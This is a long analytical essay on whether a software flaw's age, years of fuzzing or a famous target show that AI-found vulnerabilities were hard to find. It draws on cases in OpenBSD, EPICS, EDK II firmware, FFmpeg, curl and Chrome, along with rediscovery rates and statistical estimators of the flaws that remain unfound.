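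OpenBSD's developers are known for auditing, but nobody has published how many days anyone spent on the SACK code, so we don't know how much people had searched it. The model's roughly 1,000 runs cost under $20,000 in total, but we can't tell from this how many runs examined this file and missed the flaw, because Carlini and colleagues told each run to focus on a different file, starting with those the model had ranked as most likely to contain bugs. The average cost per finding is more informative. If "several dozen" findings means 36 to 60, each cost roughly $330 to $560.

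An attacker could use the flaw to repeatedly crash any OpenBSD machine that answers ordinary internet connections, which might disable a company's network, but could not use it to run commands or read files. It was the most serious flaw the model found in OpenBSD in those 1,000 runs.

### The control software of particle accelerators

EPICS, the Experimental Physics and Industrial Control System, is open-source software that runs particle accelerators and other large research facilities. In October 2026 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, disclosed four flaws in it. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Long-Hidden Flaws Patched in EPICS Research Facility Control Software* that an autonomous system had found them and that one was critical and could let an attacker run code. Al Bayan's *في أقل من 4 ساعات.. ذكاء اصطناعي يكشف 4 ثغرات* (2026) gave the discovery time in its headline as less than four hours.

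The most detailed figures come from Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company that did not make the discovery. In a comment in The IT Nerd's *AI uncovers decades-old vulnerabilities in EPICS software* (2026), Krell said the flaws were 14.5 to 31.5 years old and the search took three hours and 49 minutes. Cipher, the Causal Security system that found them, started with no knowledge of EPICS.

There is direct evidence of neglect in this case. In September 2015 auditors were examining an accelerator's control system, and Hartman (2015), in *"security audit" of EPICS / Channel Access?*, asked other users on their behalf whether anyone had ever formally assessed EPICS. Muir (2015) replied that he didn't know of any audit but predicted that one would find EPICS completely insecure. He wrote "I'm sure EPICS is riddled with them" about the kind of memory error that lets an attacker run code. All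 four flaws were already in the code when he wrote that, going by the ages Krell gave.

Muir wasn't criticising the programmers, who had designed EPICS for trusted networks and told facilities in the manual to keep saboteurs out by controlling network access. People therefore had little reason to look for such flaws. *SLAC Initiatives in Accelerator Cyber Security* (White, 2023) describes a later programme at the US accelerator laboratory SLAC to understand such weaknesses and upgrade EPICS.

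Suppose a competent outsider would need 40 hours on average to find one of the flaws. Under the model, the flaw has an even chance of lasting 31.5 years if *p*·*E* is about 0.69, which means a total of 28 hours of relevant search, or less than an hour a year. Given what Muir wrote, that is easy to believe, so the 31.5 years are very weak evidence that the flaw was hard to find.

Difficulty may still have contributed to the neglect. Krell argues that auditing unfamiliar software used to take a researcher months and yield only a handful of CVEs, so attackers and defenders both concentrated on famous products. Most of that time may have gone into learning how the system worked, after which the flaws were fairly easy to see. If so, Cipher's speed is evidence that AI can help researchers start searching an unfamiliar program quickly. That is useful, but it is a different capability from spotting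 subtle errors in code that experts have already studied. Cipher's time also covers only a search that succeeded, and calculating a success rate would require including the programs in which it found nothing.

A bug's age is also a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Muir pointed out that anyone on the same network as an EPICS controller could already change any value it managed. An attacker who could reach these flaws could therefore already interfere with the equipment, though running code on the controller would give them more control. Krell adds that facilities often avoid updates for years because rebuilding a control system means stopping experiments, so the risk may last long after a fix is available.

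### A firmware flaw found twice

The third case has signs of both neglect and scrutiny. EDK II is open-source code that most hardware makers use to build their firmware, the software that runs first when a computer starts. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) describes a flaw that one of the company's unreleased models found in it. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) reports that Google's researchers had found the same flaw in May, about four months before Anthropic did. They used a review system built on Google's Gemini models, while Anthropic's model worked from the code alone.

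The flaw affects machines that load their operating system over a network, as companies often do when setting up many servers. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware*, the firmware copies each incoming network error message into a 504-byte space. If the message is longer, the code copies the excess instead of the part that fits. It also moves its position forward by the total copied so far instead of by the length of the latest piece. An oversized message therefore overwrites other memory.

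This flaw is simpler than the OpenBSD one. To find it, a reviewer would have to ask what happens when the message is too long, which is a standard question about any fixed-size space. Yet Faisal reports, citing Anthropic, that maintainers had revised the code four times, auditors had reviewed it and fuzzing projects had targeted it. Lohn assumes that even a well-disguised flaw is found when somebody edits the line that contains it. If any of the four revisions touched the faulty lines, this flaw is an exception.

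Other evidence suggests neglect. The package containing the flaw has had no designated maintainer since mid-2023, according to The Hacker News, and in February 2026 the project ranked it as its highest-priority unmaintained package. But researchers had examined the package, and in January 2024 they disclosed nine other flaws in its code for IPv6, the newer version of the internet's addressing system. Programmers had carried the faulty calculation into that code in November 2010. Early coverage counted from that date and gave the flaw's age as 16 years, but Google and Anthropic traced it to April 2008.

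The researchers who found the nine flaws may have read the faulty loop and missed the error, which would be evidence that the bug was hard to find, or they may never have opened that file. A record of which files each audit covered would show which happened. Without one, the bug's 18 years undetected could be due to either difficulty or neglect.

### How often two people find the same flaw

If outsiders often find flaws that someone else has already found in secret, they must be searching the same place effectively. Rediscovery rates therefore estimate *p*·*E* for everyone else. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND study, calls this the collision rate, the percentage of vulnerabilities that others independently discover and disclose in a given period.

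RAND studied a private collection of more than 200 vulnerabilities from 2002 to 2016, 40% of which were still unknown to the public, according to Federal Times. The study measured how long each flaw lasted from its first private discovery until it became public, so it left out all the earlier years in which nobody knew of the flaw. The average was 6.9 years. A quarter lasted less than about 18 months and a quarter more than nine and a half years, according to SiliconANGLE's *Rand finds that unknown 'zero-day' flaws hang around a long time* (2017). Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* reported that outsiders had found only about 5.7% of a given stockpile after a year.

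These figures don't fit a single constant rate. If 5.7% of the flaws became public each year, their average life would be 17 years. An average life of 6.9 years implies a rate of about 13.5% a year, so the 5.7% figure may be a poor guide to longer periods.

In the same year, Herr, Schneier and Morris studied more than 4,300 vulnerabilities, mostly in browsers and Android, and arrived at a much higher rate. They estimated that two or more parties independently found 15% to 20% of them within a year. Herr, Ablon and colleagues discussed the question on a 2017 panel at the Black Hat security conference, *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*.

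Both rates could be right for their own samples. In the survival model, 5.7% a year corresponds to a *p*·*E* of 0.06, and 15% to 20% corresponds to 0.16 to 0.22. The higher values are about three or four times the lower one, and extra effort could explain the whole difference. Browser makers pay for reports, so many people search the same code with similar tools. The flaws in RAND's collection came from specialists, who may have searched where few others looked or found flaws that few others could find.

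Ablon warned that the RAND results apply only to similar collections, and that the study compared private data with public data when ideally it would have compared several private collections. A flaw that a second group found and also kept secret would therefore not have counted as a collision. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that critics of government secrecy worry about rediscovery by foreign spies, while the study measured how often flaws became public. Brown of Exodus, a company that has supplied a zero-day to law enforcement, told Motherboard that in his experience the average lifespan was closer to one year than to seven.

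### Secrecy when several AI systems are searching

Governments that keep vulnerabilities for spying have an interest in low rediscovery rates, because keeping a flaw secret leaves the public only slightly less safe if nobody else is likely to find it. In the RAND data, the risk of rediscovery in the first 90 days was under 1%. Lawfare observed that if such figures held for intelligence agencies, prompt disclosure would have relatively little benefit.

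AI could undermine that argument by raising everybody's *p*, their *E*, or both. If *p*·*E* for outsiders rose tenfold from RAND's level, the chance of rediscovery within a year would rise from 5.7% to 44%. The chance within 90 days, the usual period before a finder publishes, would rise from under 1% to at most about 10%. The tenfold rise is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the real one.

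The EDK II flaw shows that a second party can find a bug while a fix is still in preparation. Google found the flaw in May and Anthropic in early September, and the EDK II project published its advisory on 22 October. In Faisal's account, Anthropic treated the overlap as a warning that others with similar tools could have found the flaw too. That concern is reasonable, but one case doesn't show how often such overlaps happen. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to maintainers by November, and calculating a rate would require knowing how many of them someone else had also found.

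Even a modest rediscovery rate matters when repairs are slow. Anthropic knew of patches for 629 of those findings, which leaves 4,458 without a known patch. If all of these are real and still open, outsiders would find about 250 of them within a year at RAND's rate, and about 890 at a 20% rate. Some of those outsiders would be other defenders, as Google was, so these figures are not forecasts of attacks.

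A flaw can remain a risk long after it is made public. ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026) noted in early December that exploit code for the EDK II flaw was reportedly public, while fixes for most servers had yet to arrive. It reported no known attacks. An attacker has to reach the machine over the network during its brief startup, and needs to know the exact firmware build to do more than crash it. These limits reduce the risk regardless of the flaw's age.

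### Estimating what nobody has found

Overlap between the flaws that different searchers find can also help estimate how many remain. Ecologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to count fish. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then count how many fish in the next catch are marked.

Suppose one searcher finds 40 flaws in a program and another finds 30, including six of the first searcher's 40, or 15%. If those 40 are typical, the second searcher found about 15% of all the flaws, so the total is about 200. In general, the estimated total is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap, here 40 × 30 / 6 = 200. Together the searchers found 64 different flaws, which leaves about 136 still unfound.

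A small overlap makes the estimate unstable. With four flaws in common it would be 300, and with ten it would be 120. It also depends on several assumptions:

- Nobody adds or fixes flaws between the two searches.
- Every report describes a real flaw, and the searchers can tell when two reports describe the same one.
- Finding a flaw in one search makes it neither more nor less likely that the other search finds it. In practice, this usually requires that flaws don't differ much in how easy they are to find.

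Similar AI models are likely to violate the last assumption. They learn from much of the same public code and may recognise the same patterns. They may also start with the same files if, as in Anthropic's tests, they first rank files by how likely each is to contain a bug. Suppose the program has 200 flaws, but both models can recognise only the same 50. One finds 40 of those and the other finds 30. Even if their successes within the 50 are independent, they will have about 24 in common, because 80% × 60% × 50 = 24. The estimate is then 40 × 30 / 24 = 50, which omits the 150 flaws that neither model can recognise.

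The estimate will instead be far too high if two teams divide the files between them, because they will find few flaws in common however thoroughly they search. The same happens if maintainers fix the first team's findings before the second team starts.

Two searchers with very different methods, such as a language model and a human auditor, would give a more believable estimate of the total number of flaws if both examined the same version of the same files and published everything they found. The estimate would still be too low if some flaws were hard for both to find. Google and Anthropic have publicly reported one flaw in common in EDK II. Without their full lists for the same code, nobody can tell whether they found the same flaw because few remain or only because the two systems notice the same things.

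## What it means that a bug survived years of fuzzing

Fuzzing is automated testing that feeds a program many generated inputs and checks for failures. If a fuzzer ran the code containing a bug and still missed it for years, the bug was hard to find by fuzzing, but someone reading the code might have spotted it quickly.

Finders often mention fuzzing because it is the one kind of search effort that comes with a count, the number of inputs generated, and that count is enormous. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) reports that Google's OSS-Fuzz, which continuously fuzzes important open-source projects, was generating about 10 trillion inputs a day for more than 50 projects. Most of those inputs could never have triggered a given bug, so the total is a poor measure of how thoroughly anyone had searched for it.

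### How a fuzzer works

The most popular fuzzers are coverage-guided, meaning they use a record of the code each input ran to decide what to try next.

1. A programmer writes a short test program, called a harness, that passes inputs to the code under test, and supplies a few valid files as seeds.
2. The fuzzer picks a seed and mutates it, for example by flipping a bit, overwriting some bytes or copying a block.
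3. The program runs on the mutated file.
4. Extra instructions in the program record which branches of the code ran and roughly how often. If the file reached something new, the fuzzer keeps it as another seed.
5. A failure detector stops the program if something goes wrong. A common one, AddressSanitizer, raises an alarm when the program reads or writes memory it shouldn't.

The fuzzer then picks another seed and repeats the cycle, often thousands of times a second.

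Suppose a program crashes only if its input starts with the characters BUG!, which it checks one at a time. Random guessing would take about 4.3 billion tries on average, because four bytes have 256^4 possible values. With coverage feedback, an input that starts with B gets one check further than the others, so the fuzzer keeps it. If each mutation sets one of the four bytes, chosen at random, to a random value, and the fuzzer always mutates its best input so far, each character takes about 1,024 tries (4 × 256) on average, and all four take about 4,100.

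The fuzzer loses this feedback if the program compares all four characters at once, because a guess with three correct characters then runs the same code as a guess with none. *Fuzzing* (Böhme and Cadar, 2020) describes another kind of fuzzer, called white-box, that analyses the program and uses a constraint solver to work out which input leads down each path. Such a tool could solve the four-character check directly, so whether a bug is hard to fuzz depends on the fuzzer.

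### Why a flaw can survive

A fuzzer can't find a bug in code it never runs. Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023) point out in *Reachable Coverage* that the code a fuzzer can reach depends on the harness and the seeds as well as the tool. A harness that passes in only video will never test an audio decoder, however long it runs.

One of the flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found in FFmpeg, the video library, suggests that testing can be uneven even within a heavily fuzzed project. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-8E67XSC7 · ffmpeg/ffmpeg* (2026) describes a memory error in the decoder for the ADPCM PSXC audio format. The model and an outside security firm both rated it high severity, and three fuzzing runs aimed at that decoder triggered it. Ordinary fuzzing exposed this flaw, so either the code was new or earlier fuzzers had spent little time on it.

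Sometimes the fuzzer runs the buggy code but almost never builds an input that makes it fail. The failure might require a correct checksum, consistent values in two distant fields, or an extremely large number of some item. Coverage feedback helps only if an input that meets part of the condition runs new code.

A fuzzer can also trigger a flaw without detecting it. Böhme mentions a 2017 bug in software run by Cloudflare, which handles traffic for millions of websites. The bug leaked private keys and passwords, and a program can do that without crashing. AddressSanitizer catches many leaks because they involve reading the wrong memory, but it wouldn't detect a program accepting a wrong password, since every memory access would be legitimate. Other tools detect some other failures, such as timing errors in the Linux kernel.

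Anthropic's April tests had the same limitation. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors, partly because AddressSanitizer confirms them reliably. All 112 bugs that an earlier model reported in Firefox were real. In the April tests, the model and a fuzzer relied on the same kind of check to recognise a failure, so the model's advantage was in choosing inputs.

The remaining possibility is that the fuzzer would have found the flaw eventually, but nobody ran it for long enough.

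### The rising price of the next bug

Running a fuzzer for longer brings rapidly diminishing returns. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, ran two popular fuzzers, AFL and LibFuzzer, on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. They then used the recorded campaigns to calculate what extra machines would have achieved, assuming that two machines would do six hours of work in three. Real machines would do somewhat worse, because they have to share their discoveries.

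Each time the number of machines doubled, fuzzing found roughly the same number of additional bugs, so the number of machines needed grew exponentially with the number of new bugs. Adding machines was more effective at finding the same bugs faster. One machine took just under six hours to find crashes in 166 test campaigns, and 512 machines would have needed less than a minute.

The explanation is that test inputs trigger some bugs far less often than others. Suppose a program has ten bugs. One input in a thousand triggers the easiest, one in ten thousand triggers the next, and so on, down to one in a trillion for the hardest. A machine that tries 1,000 inputs a second needs about a second on average to find the easiest bug, 28 hours to find the sixth and 32 years to find the tenth.

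| Machines | Flaws found in a week, on average | Time to match one machine's week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5 | 7 days |
| 10 | 7.5 | 17 hours |
| 100 | 8.5 | 1.7 hours |
| 1,000 | 9.5 | 10 minutes |

Each tenfold increase in machines lets fuzzing find one more flaw. This pattern depends on the flaws' rarity varying by many orders of magnitude, and Böhme and Falk note that it would fail if all the flaws were equally rare. Their data also contain exceptions. In Wireshark, a network analyser, 64 machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight did. In the library libxml2, coverage suddenly rose faster than expected. Böhme and Falk extended those runs to three months and found two phases, each with its own steady gain per doubling.

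Extra time has the same effect as extra machines. If the code and the fuzzer stay the same, going from one year of fuzzing to ten should turn up about as many new bugs as going from one day to ten days. Ten years of fuzzing is only one doubling of five years, so the number of years a bug survived is weaker evidence of difficulty than it seems.

The law also affects who can find a surviving bug. Böhme and Falk imagine that Google finds nothing more with 25,000 machines, then finds five critical bugs in a month with 2.5 million. An attacker with the same fuzzer would need about 250 million machines to find another five. Heavy fuzzing therefore protects well against attackers who use the same fuzzer, but much less against anyone with a different method.

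Several practitioners made a similar point when Böhme and Falk asked for comments. Cornelius Aschermann replied that the difficulty of finding a bug isn't fixed, because better mutations and feedback can reduce the effort needed by orders of magnitude. For example, a fuzzer given the grammar of a file format generates far fewer files that the program immediately rejects. Andrey Konovalov suggested building better fuzzers instead of scaling up existing ones. If a language model finds a bug that fuzzers missed, it may likewise have succeeded because it works differently, and the size of the fuzzing effort doesn't measure how capable the model is.

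According to *Fuzzing at Scale* (2024), concentrating machines on a few famous programs leaves "even trivial bugs" in all the others, where finding each bug would take much less computing time.

### Estimating what the fuzzer has missed

Böhme borrowed methods from ecology that need only one search, unlike the related capture–recapture method, which counts fish by marking them and needs two. Böhme's methods treat each test input as an animal caught in a rainforest and each path it takes through the program as a species. There are probably many unseen species if many have turned up exactly once, and few if almost all have turned up repeatedly.

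The Good–Turing estimator gives the chance that the next animal caught will be a new species as the number of species seen exactly once divided by the number of animals caught. Böhme ran AFL on libjpeg-turbo, a widely used image library. After a day and 124.8 million inputs, 95 paths had turned up exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was 95 / 124,800,000, or about one in 1.3 million. An input that exposes a new vulnerability also counts as a new species, so the chance that the next input exposes one should be no higher than that.

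The estimated risk is the chance that the next input finds a flaw, which is very different from the chance that the program contains one. Suppose a program has a flaw that the fuzzer triggers only once in a trillion inputs. The estimated risk could be tiny and correct, yet an attacker who understood the flaw could build the right input on the first attempt. Böhme adds that these estimates apply only to inputs the fuzzer can generate.

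A related formula estimates how many paths exist in total:

total ≈ *S* + *f*₁² / (2*f*₂)

Here *S* is the number of paths found so far, *f*₁ is the number seen once and *f*₂ is the number seen twice. After 12 hours on libjpeg-turbo, the estimated total was about 6,370 paths. After 24 hours it was about 5,200, which suggested that the fuzzer had found 98% of them, but by the end of the week it had found 5,392.

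Liyanage and colleagues found that this kind of error is common. They tested seven estimators, and on programs whose true total was unknown, all seven predicted a ceiling that the fuzzer later passed. They also plotted coverage from week-long campaigns on 32 programs with 11 fuzzers. On a logarithmic time scale, coverage showed no sign of levelling off for 31 of the programs. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes a way to check how far such estimates can be trusted.

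Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, corrected an error in the other direction. When testers count pieces of code instead of whole paths, one run can cover hundreds of new pieces at once, and the Good–Turing formula counts each of them separately. In their illustration, the hundredth run enters a rarely visited part of the program and covers about a thousand new pieces. The estimated probability jumps from 0.04 to 10.21, although a probability cannot exceed 1. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that cover at least one piece of code seen only once. Three of the 100 runs do, so the estimate is 0.03. On eight real programs, this method's typical error was a fifth of the older one's.

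These estimators help projects decide when to stop fuzzing. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Lee and colleagues) gives the example of ending a campaign once it finds fewer than ten new branches in 15 minutes. That is a sensible way to save money, but the project may stop with many bugs still in the code.

### What years of fuzzing look like in practice

OSS-Fuzz found about 41,000 bugs in more than 650 projects in its first five years, according to Liyanage and colleagues, so a bug that survived years of this fuzzing was probably hard for fuzzers to find. How strong that evidence is depends on what the fuzzers were doing while the bug went undetected.

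Liyanage and colleagues checked 138 OSS-Fuzz projects and found that, in 72% of them, the fuzzers were running no more functions than they had five months earlier. In the rest, the typical gain was just over 2%. They concluded that the fuzzers had run out of new code to reach. The exponential law allows another explanation: if fuzzers had already worked on a project for three years, another five months would be only about a fifth of a doubling in total fuzzing time, so one would expect little progress even with plenty of reachable code left.

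In most projects, Google's analysis tool listed 30% or more of the reachable functions as never run by fuzzers. Liyanage and colleagues doubted this, partly because the tool also failed to list many functions that fuzzers had run. Whether or not the tool's figures are right, a bug in a function that no fuzzer has run has never been exposed to fuzzing, even if its project has been in OSS-Fuzz for years.

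Fuzzers also find bugs at an uneven rate. *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (2021) found long quiet periods broken by bursts of discoveries, so a quiet year is weak evidence that a project has no bugs left. Google's system for allocating machines strengthens this pattern by giving more time to targets where fuzzers are still reaching new code. A program that seems to have nothing left to find gets less machine time, so its later years of "continuous fuzzing" may involve much less fuzzing than its first.

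Alexopoulos and colleagues studied vulnerability lifetimes and found no effect of automated testing in Linux. They had expected a clear effect after modern fuzzers came into wide use around 2016. Fuzzers would first expose many very old flaws, raising the average lifetime of fixed flaws, and later catch new flaws quickly, lowering it. The team compared memory errors, which fuzzers are best suited to find, with all other Linux flaws fixed between 2011 and 2020. Lifetimes in the two groups followed much the same trend, with no rise and fall.

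USB drivers may help explain why. Four of the five longest-lived flaws with known starting dates were in Linux, and each had lasted nearly 14 years. The kernel fuzzer syzkaller found two of the four, both in USB drivers. Konovalov, who had advised building better fuzzers, reported one batch of USB flaws in 2017 and another in 2019, after returning to the project. Other researchers wrote a fuzzer that imitates USB devices in software and found more flaws in versions of Linux that people had already fuzzed extensively.

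By the start of 2019, those two USB flaws had survived about three years of modern fuzzing of the Linux kernel. Fuzzing still found them once someone went back to that part of the code. Alexopoulos and colleagues conclude that calling even a small part of a complex system "already fuzzed" can be misleading.

Their result doesn't show that fuzzing failed to make Linux safer, because a study based on CVEs leaves out many of the bugs that fuzzers caught early, which would have lowered the average. Programmers had fixed more than 3,000 bugs that syzkaller found, and most of those bugs never received a CVE number, in some cases because the fix came before the next release.

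Anyone who claims that every fuzzer missed a bug should also say which fuzzers people ran and for how long. Researchers commonly compare fuzzers by how much code they cover in a day, but Liyanage and colleagues call the time limit an arbitrary convention. The best fuzzer after an hour can be the worst after a day. Böhme and Falk recommend comparing how long fuzzers take to find the same bugs, because even a small gain in coverage within a fixed time can require exponentially more work.

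### A video frame with 65,536 slices

The 16-year-old FFmpeg flaw in Anthropic's April announcement is a good test of what fuzzing can show, because fuzzers had run the code. Anthropic said automated tools had run the faulty line five million times without anyone noticing the problem (PiunikaWeb, 2026).

The flaw is in FFmpeg's decoder for H.264, a common video format. Each frame consists of blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, which the format groups into slices. The decoder sometimes uses data from a neighbouring block, but only if that block is in the same slice. It therefore keeps a table of which slice each position belongs to. Each entry can hold any number from 0 to 65,535, and the programmers used 65,535 to mean that the position belongs to no slice. The counter that numbers the slices can go higher than 65,535.

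Real frames have a handful of slices, so the two uses of 65,535 never clash. In a frame with 65,536 slices, numbered from 0, the last slice is number 65,535. When the decoder checks for a neighbour of a block in that slice beyond the edge of the picture, it reads the "no slice" marker, which matches the current slice number. It then treats the nonexistent block as a real neighbour, writes outside its memory and crashes. The choice of marker was a mistake made in 2003, and it became a vulnerability in 2010.

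A coverage-guided fuzzer gets almost no guidance towards a frame with 65,536 slices, because each extra slice runs the same code as the one before. AFL records how often a branch runs, but only in broad ranges, and the highest range includes every count from 128 upwards. Going from 128 slices to 65,536 therefore takes nine doublings without any feedback. If one mutation in a thousand happened to double the number of slices, the chance of nine in a row would be one in 10^27.

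If the slices don't overlap, the frame would also need at least 65,536 blocks, or 16.8 million pixels, about twice as many as a 4K television picture. Fuzzers usually work with small files because the program processes them faster.

Someone reading the code can work out the dangerous number of slices without searching for it, by noticing that the table entries are limited, that the slice counter isn't, and that 65,535 has a special meaning. But these facts are in different functions, and human reviewers had missed the connection, so the flaw wasn't obvious from reading the code either.

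Later, the blogger tosanjay had an earlier Claude model, Sonnet 4.6, look for the flaw in the compiled program, without the source code. The model flagged the pattern for under $12, but tosanjay already knew about the flaw, directed the model to the H.264 code and had to refine the analysis tool's rules after a first attempt fell short. The final report marked the finding as plausible but unverified. The experiment suggests that a cheaper model can recognise the pattern with help, but it can't show how hard the flaw was to find without help. Anthropic's own search of FFmpeg, which also found several other vulnerabilities, took several hundred runs and cost about $10,000 in total.

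A fuzzer can run a line of code five million times while testing far fewer than five million different videos. A full-HD frame has 8,160 blocks, so a line that runs once per block would run five million times in about 25 seconds of film. Even with five million independent test videos, the survival model from the previous section would imply only that each video from these fuzzers probably had less than about a one in 1.7 million chance of triggering the flaw. That is good evidence that the flaw was hard for those fuzzers to find, but it doesn't show how hard it was to find by reading the code.

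Surviving years of fuzzing also doesn't show how harmful a bug is. Anthropic judged this flaw not critical, because it lets an attacker write only a few bytes outside the intended memory. Fuzzers missed the flaw because triggering it takes a rare structure, a frame with 65,536 slices, but an attacker who knows this can produce one with a short script.

The largest number of slices in any test video would be a more useful figure than the number of runs, five million. If it was 40, no run came close to triggering the flaw, and another five million like them would have added almost nothing.

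## Whether a famous target means a hard target

A flaw in a famous program seems harder to find than the same flaw in an obscure one, because so many people have presumably looked for it already. That inference needs three premises:

1. People have searched the project heavily for flaws.
2. Their searches covered the component that contains this flaw, at a time when the flaw was already there.
3. They used methods that could have found a flaw of this kind.

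A target's fame is good evidence for the first premise but weak evidence for the other two. If each premise has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true is only about 51%.

### The first scan of curl

The data-transfer tool curl is a good test because few projects satisfy the first premise so well, and its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, writes openly about what AI scans find in it. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) counted 176,000 lines of code and calculated that each had been written and rewritten 4.14 times on average. The project had fuzzed the code for years and, over the previous eight to ten months, had also used AI tools from AISLE, Zeropath and OpenAI. Those tools led to 200 to 300 bug fixes and probably a dozen or more CVEs.

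Stenberg accepted an offer of access to Claude Mythos Preview, but after weeks of delay, someone who already had access scanned curl instead. The report Stenberg received on 6 May listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, curl's security team accepted one as a vulnerability and rated it low severity. Of the other four, three were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already describes, and the team classed one as an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty other bugs, with barely any false alarms.

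Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing, although he considers AI tools in general far better than older code analysers. He also pointed out that earlier AI tools ran when curl had more bugs left, and ones that were easier to find, which is a reason not to rank the tools by their bug counts.

Many people responded that curl is among the most scrutinised code in existence. In a later post, *The pressure*, Stenberg agreed that this might be true and credited decades of deliberate work, but added that curl still had security problems. The response also shows that a famous program's reputation can be used to excuse a model that finds almost nothing, as well as to make a model that finds a flaw look impressive. Neither result is evidence about the model if both count in its favour.

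### Fifty more flaws in five months

Curl had published 188 CVEs by the time of the scan. By 14 October the total was 239.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 6 May | Report of the first Mythos scan | 1 low |
| 24 June | Release 8.21.0, which fixed the Mythos find and others | 18, none above medium |
| 2 September | Release 8.22.0 | 1 medium, 8 low |
| 14 October | Release 8.23.0 | 1 high, 23 low |

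*Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) announced one high-severity flaw and 21 others a week before the October release. Two more were added before the release.

The high-severity flaw was in how curl handled uploads over HTTP/2, a version of the web's transfer protocol. *A UAF turned RCE* (Stenberg, 2026) explains that if a malicious server interrupted an upload in a particular way, curl kept using a piece of memory after releasing it. The server could then place its own data there and, under strict conditions, make curl run an attacker's code. Every release since February 2025 had contained the flaw, according to *curl Patches HTTP/2 Upload Flaw After PoC Demonstrates Client-Side Code Execution* (The Hacker News, 2026).

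The flaw was therefore in the code that Mythos scanned in May. The May report listed HTTP/2 among the areas covered and recorded no memory-safety vulnerabilities. The second premise was true in this case, because the scan covered the right component, but the scan still missed a serious flaw there.

At least 28 of the flaws that curl published between June and October were already present in May, judging by the versions they affected: the 18 from June, the nine from September and the high-severity one. The scan found one of them, or under 4%. This shows how little we can infer about the remaining flaws from a short list of findings. It isn't a fair score for the model, because this was one scan, and finding the other 27 took many people and several tools.

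A scan may report few flaws because the program has few or because the scan misses most of them. For example, a scan that detects every flaw will find one in a program that contains only one, while a scan with a 3.6% chance of detecting each flaw will find one on average in a program that contains 28. Telling these cases apart requires a separate estimate of the detection rate, which a tester could get by planting 20 realistic flaws in the code beforehand. If the scan finds 15 of them, the detection rate is about 75%, and finding one flaw that wasn't planted suggests that the program had one or two. If the scan finds only one of the planted flaws, the rate is about 5%, and finding one that wasn't planted suggests that the program had about 20.

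Repeating a scan can also turn up more bugs. Google scans its Chrome browser repeatedly because the AI models' output varies between runs, according to Help Net Security's *AI takes on a bigger role in finding Chrome vulnerabilities*.

### Two empty lists

By late August, two leading AI systems had stopped finding vulnerabilities in curl. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) quotes a 24 August post in which Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find no more and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. AISLE then scanned curl and filed 29 reports. Within days, curl's security team had accepted six as low-severity vulnerabilities, all of which had been in the code since before the May scan.

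Fort presents this as a six-to-zero victory. AISLE sells such scans, and the zero leaves out what Mythos and Codex Security had found in earlier rounds. But Stenberg had published the empty lists before AISLE filed its reports, and curl's maintainers decided which reports were valid. The empty lists from two strong systems didn't mean that curl had no bugs left to find.

Three weeks later, on 15 September, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported the high-severity flaw, found using the company's newer scanning service. It was curl's first flaw of that severity since October 2023. Anthropic's model had stopped producing new findings in August, but the company found this flaw with a different set-up.

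Publicity about the first scan probably contributed to the later finds. AISLE (2026) wrote that Stenberg's May post prompted a wave of research that led to the record June release. By late May, curl was receiving security reports at twice the 2025 rate. A program's fame can therefore attract a lot of searching in a short time, so a claim that "everyone has looked" may be true in June even if it was false in April.

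On 5 December, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] December 5, 2026*, reported 19 more CVEs waiting for the next release and 25 new findings from Anthropic's service to review. An earlier batch of 45 findings had yielded five confirmed vulnerabilities, all low severity.

### An old project with new code

Curl's reputation comes from thirty years of work, but much of its code is younger. Of the latest 21 flaws in curl's own table as of 2 September, seven first appeared in versions after 8.12.0, which came out in February 2025. Those seven were less than 19 months old, so audits from before 2025 couldn't have found them. Another of the 21 dates back to version 7.7, from early 2001.

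Having more contributors can increase both the scrutiny a project receives and the number of flaws in it. The code that curl uses today is the work of 573 people, and each person who edits a line may notice an old mistake or make a new one. A count of contributors doesn't show which effect is larger, so we can't infer from it that a project has fewer flaws.

The 2001 flaw is better evidence of difficulty because it was present during all of curl's audits, but how much better depends on whether the auditors examined the right code in the right configuration. Curl could reuse a connection without checking that all the settings for the user's certificate still matched, so a tester who made one transfer at a time would never have triggered the flaw. Fort makes a similar point about AISLE's six finds, which involved narrow configurations and subtle interactions. Curl supports so many options and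 protocols that people could test the common combinations for decades and leave most of the others untested.

### Thirteen years in Chrome

Chrome has a richer owner than curl and even more reason to be closely scrutinized. In July 2026, Google described a flaw that had been in the browser for more than 13 years before an AI system built on its Gemini models found it. Chrome runs the code of web pages in restricted processes called renderers. This restriction, called a sandbox, is meant to stop an attacker who takes over a renderer from reaching the rest of the computer. The flaw would have let such an attacker trick the browser into reading files on the user's machine.

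Google had used language models to look for Chrome flaws since 2023, but it had not searched all parts of the browser equally. An earlier agent, Big Sleep, found bugs in the JavaScript engine and the graphics code. The Gemini system, built in early 2026, searched more of the codebase. The second premise is therefore uncertain for AI searches before 2026. Google's account also doesn't show how closely people had examined the faulty code by hand.

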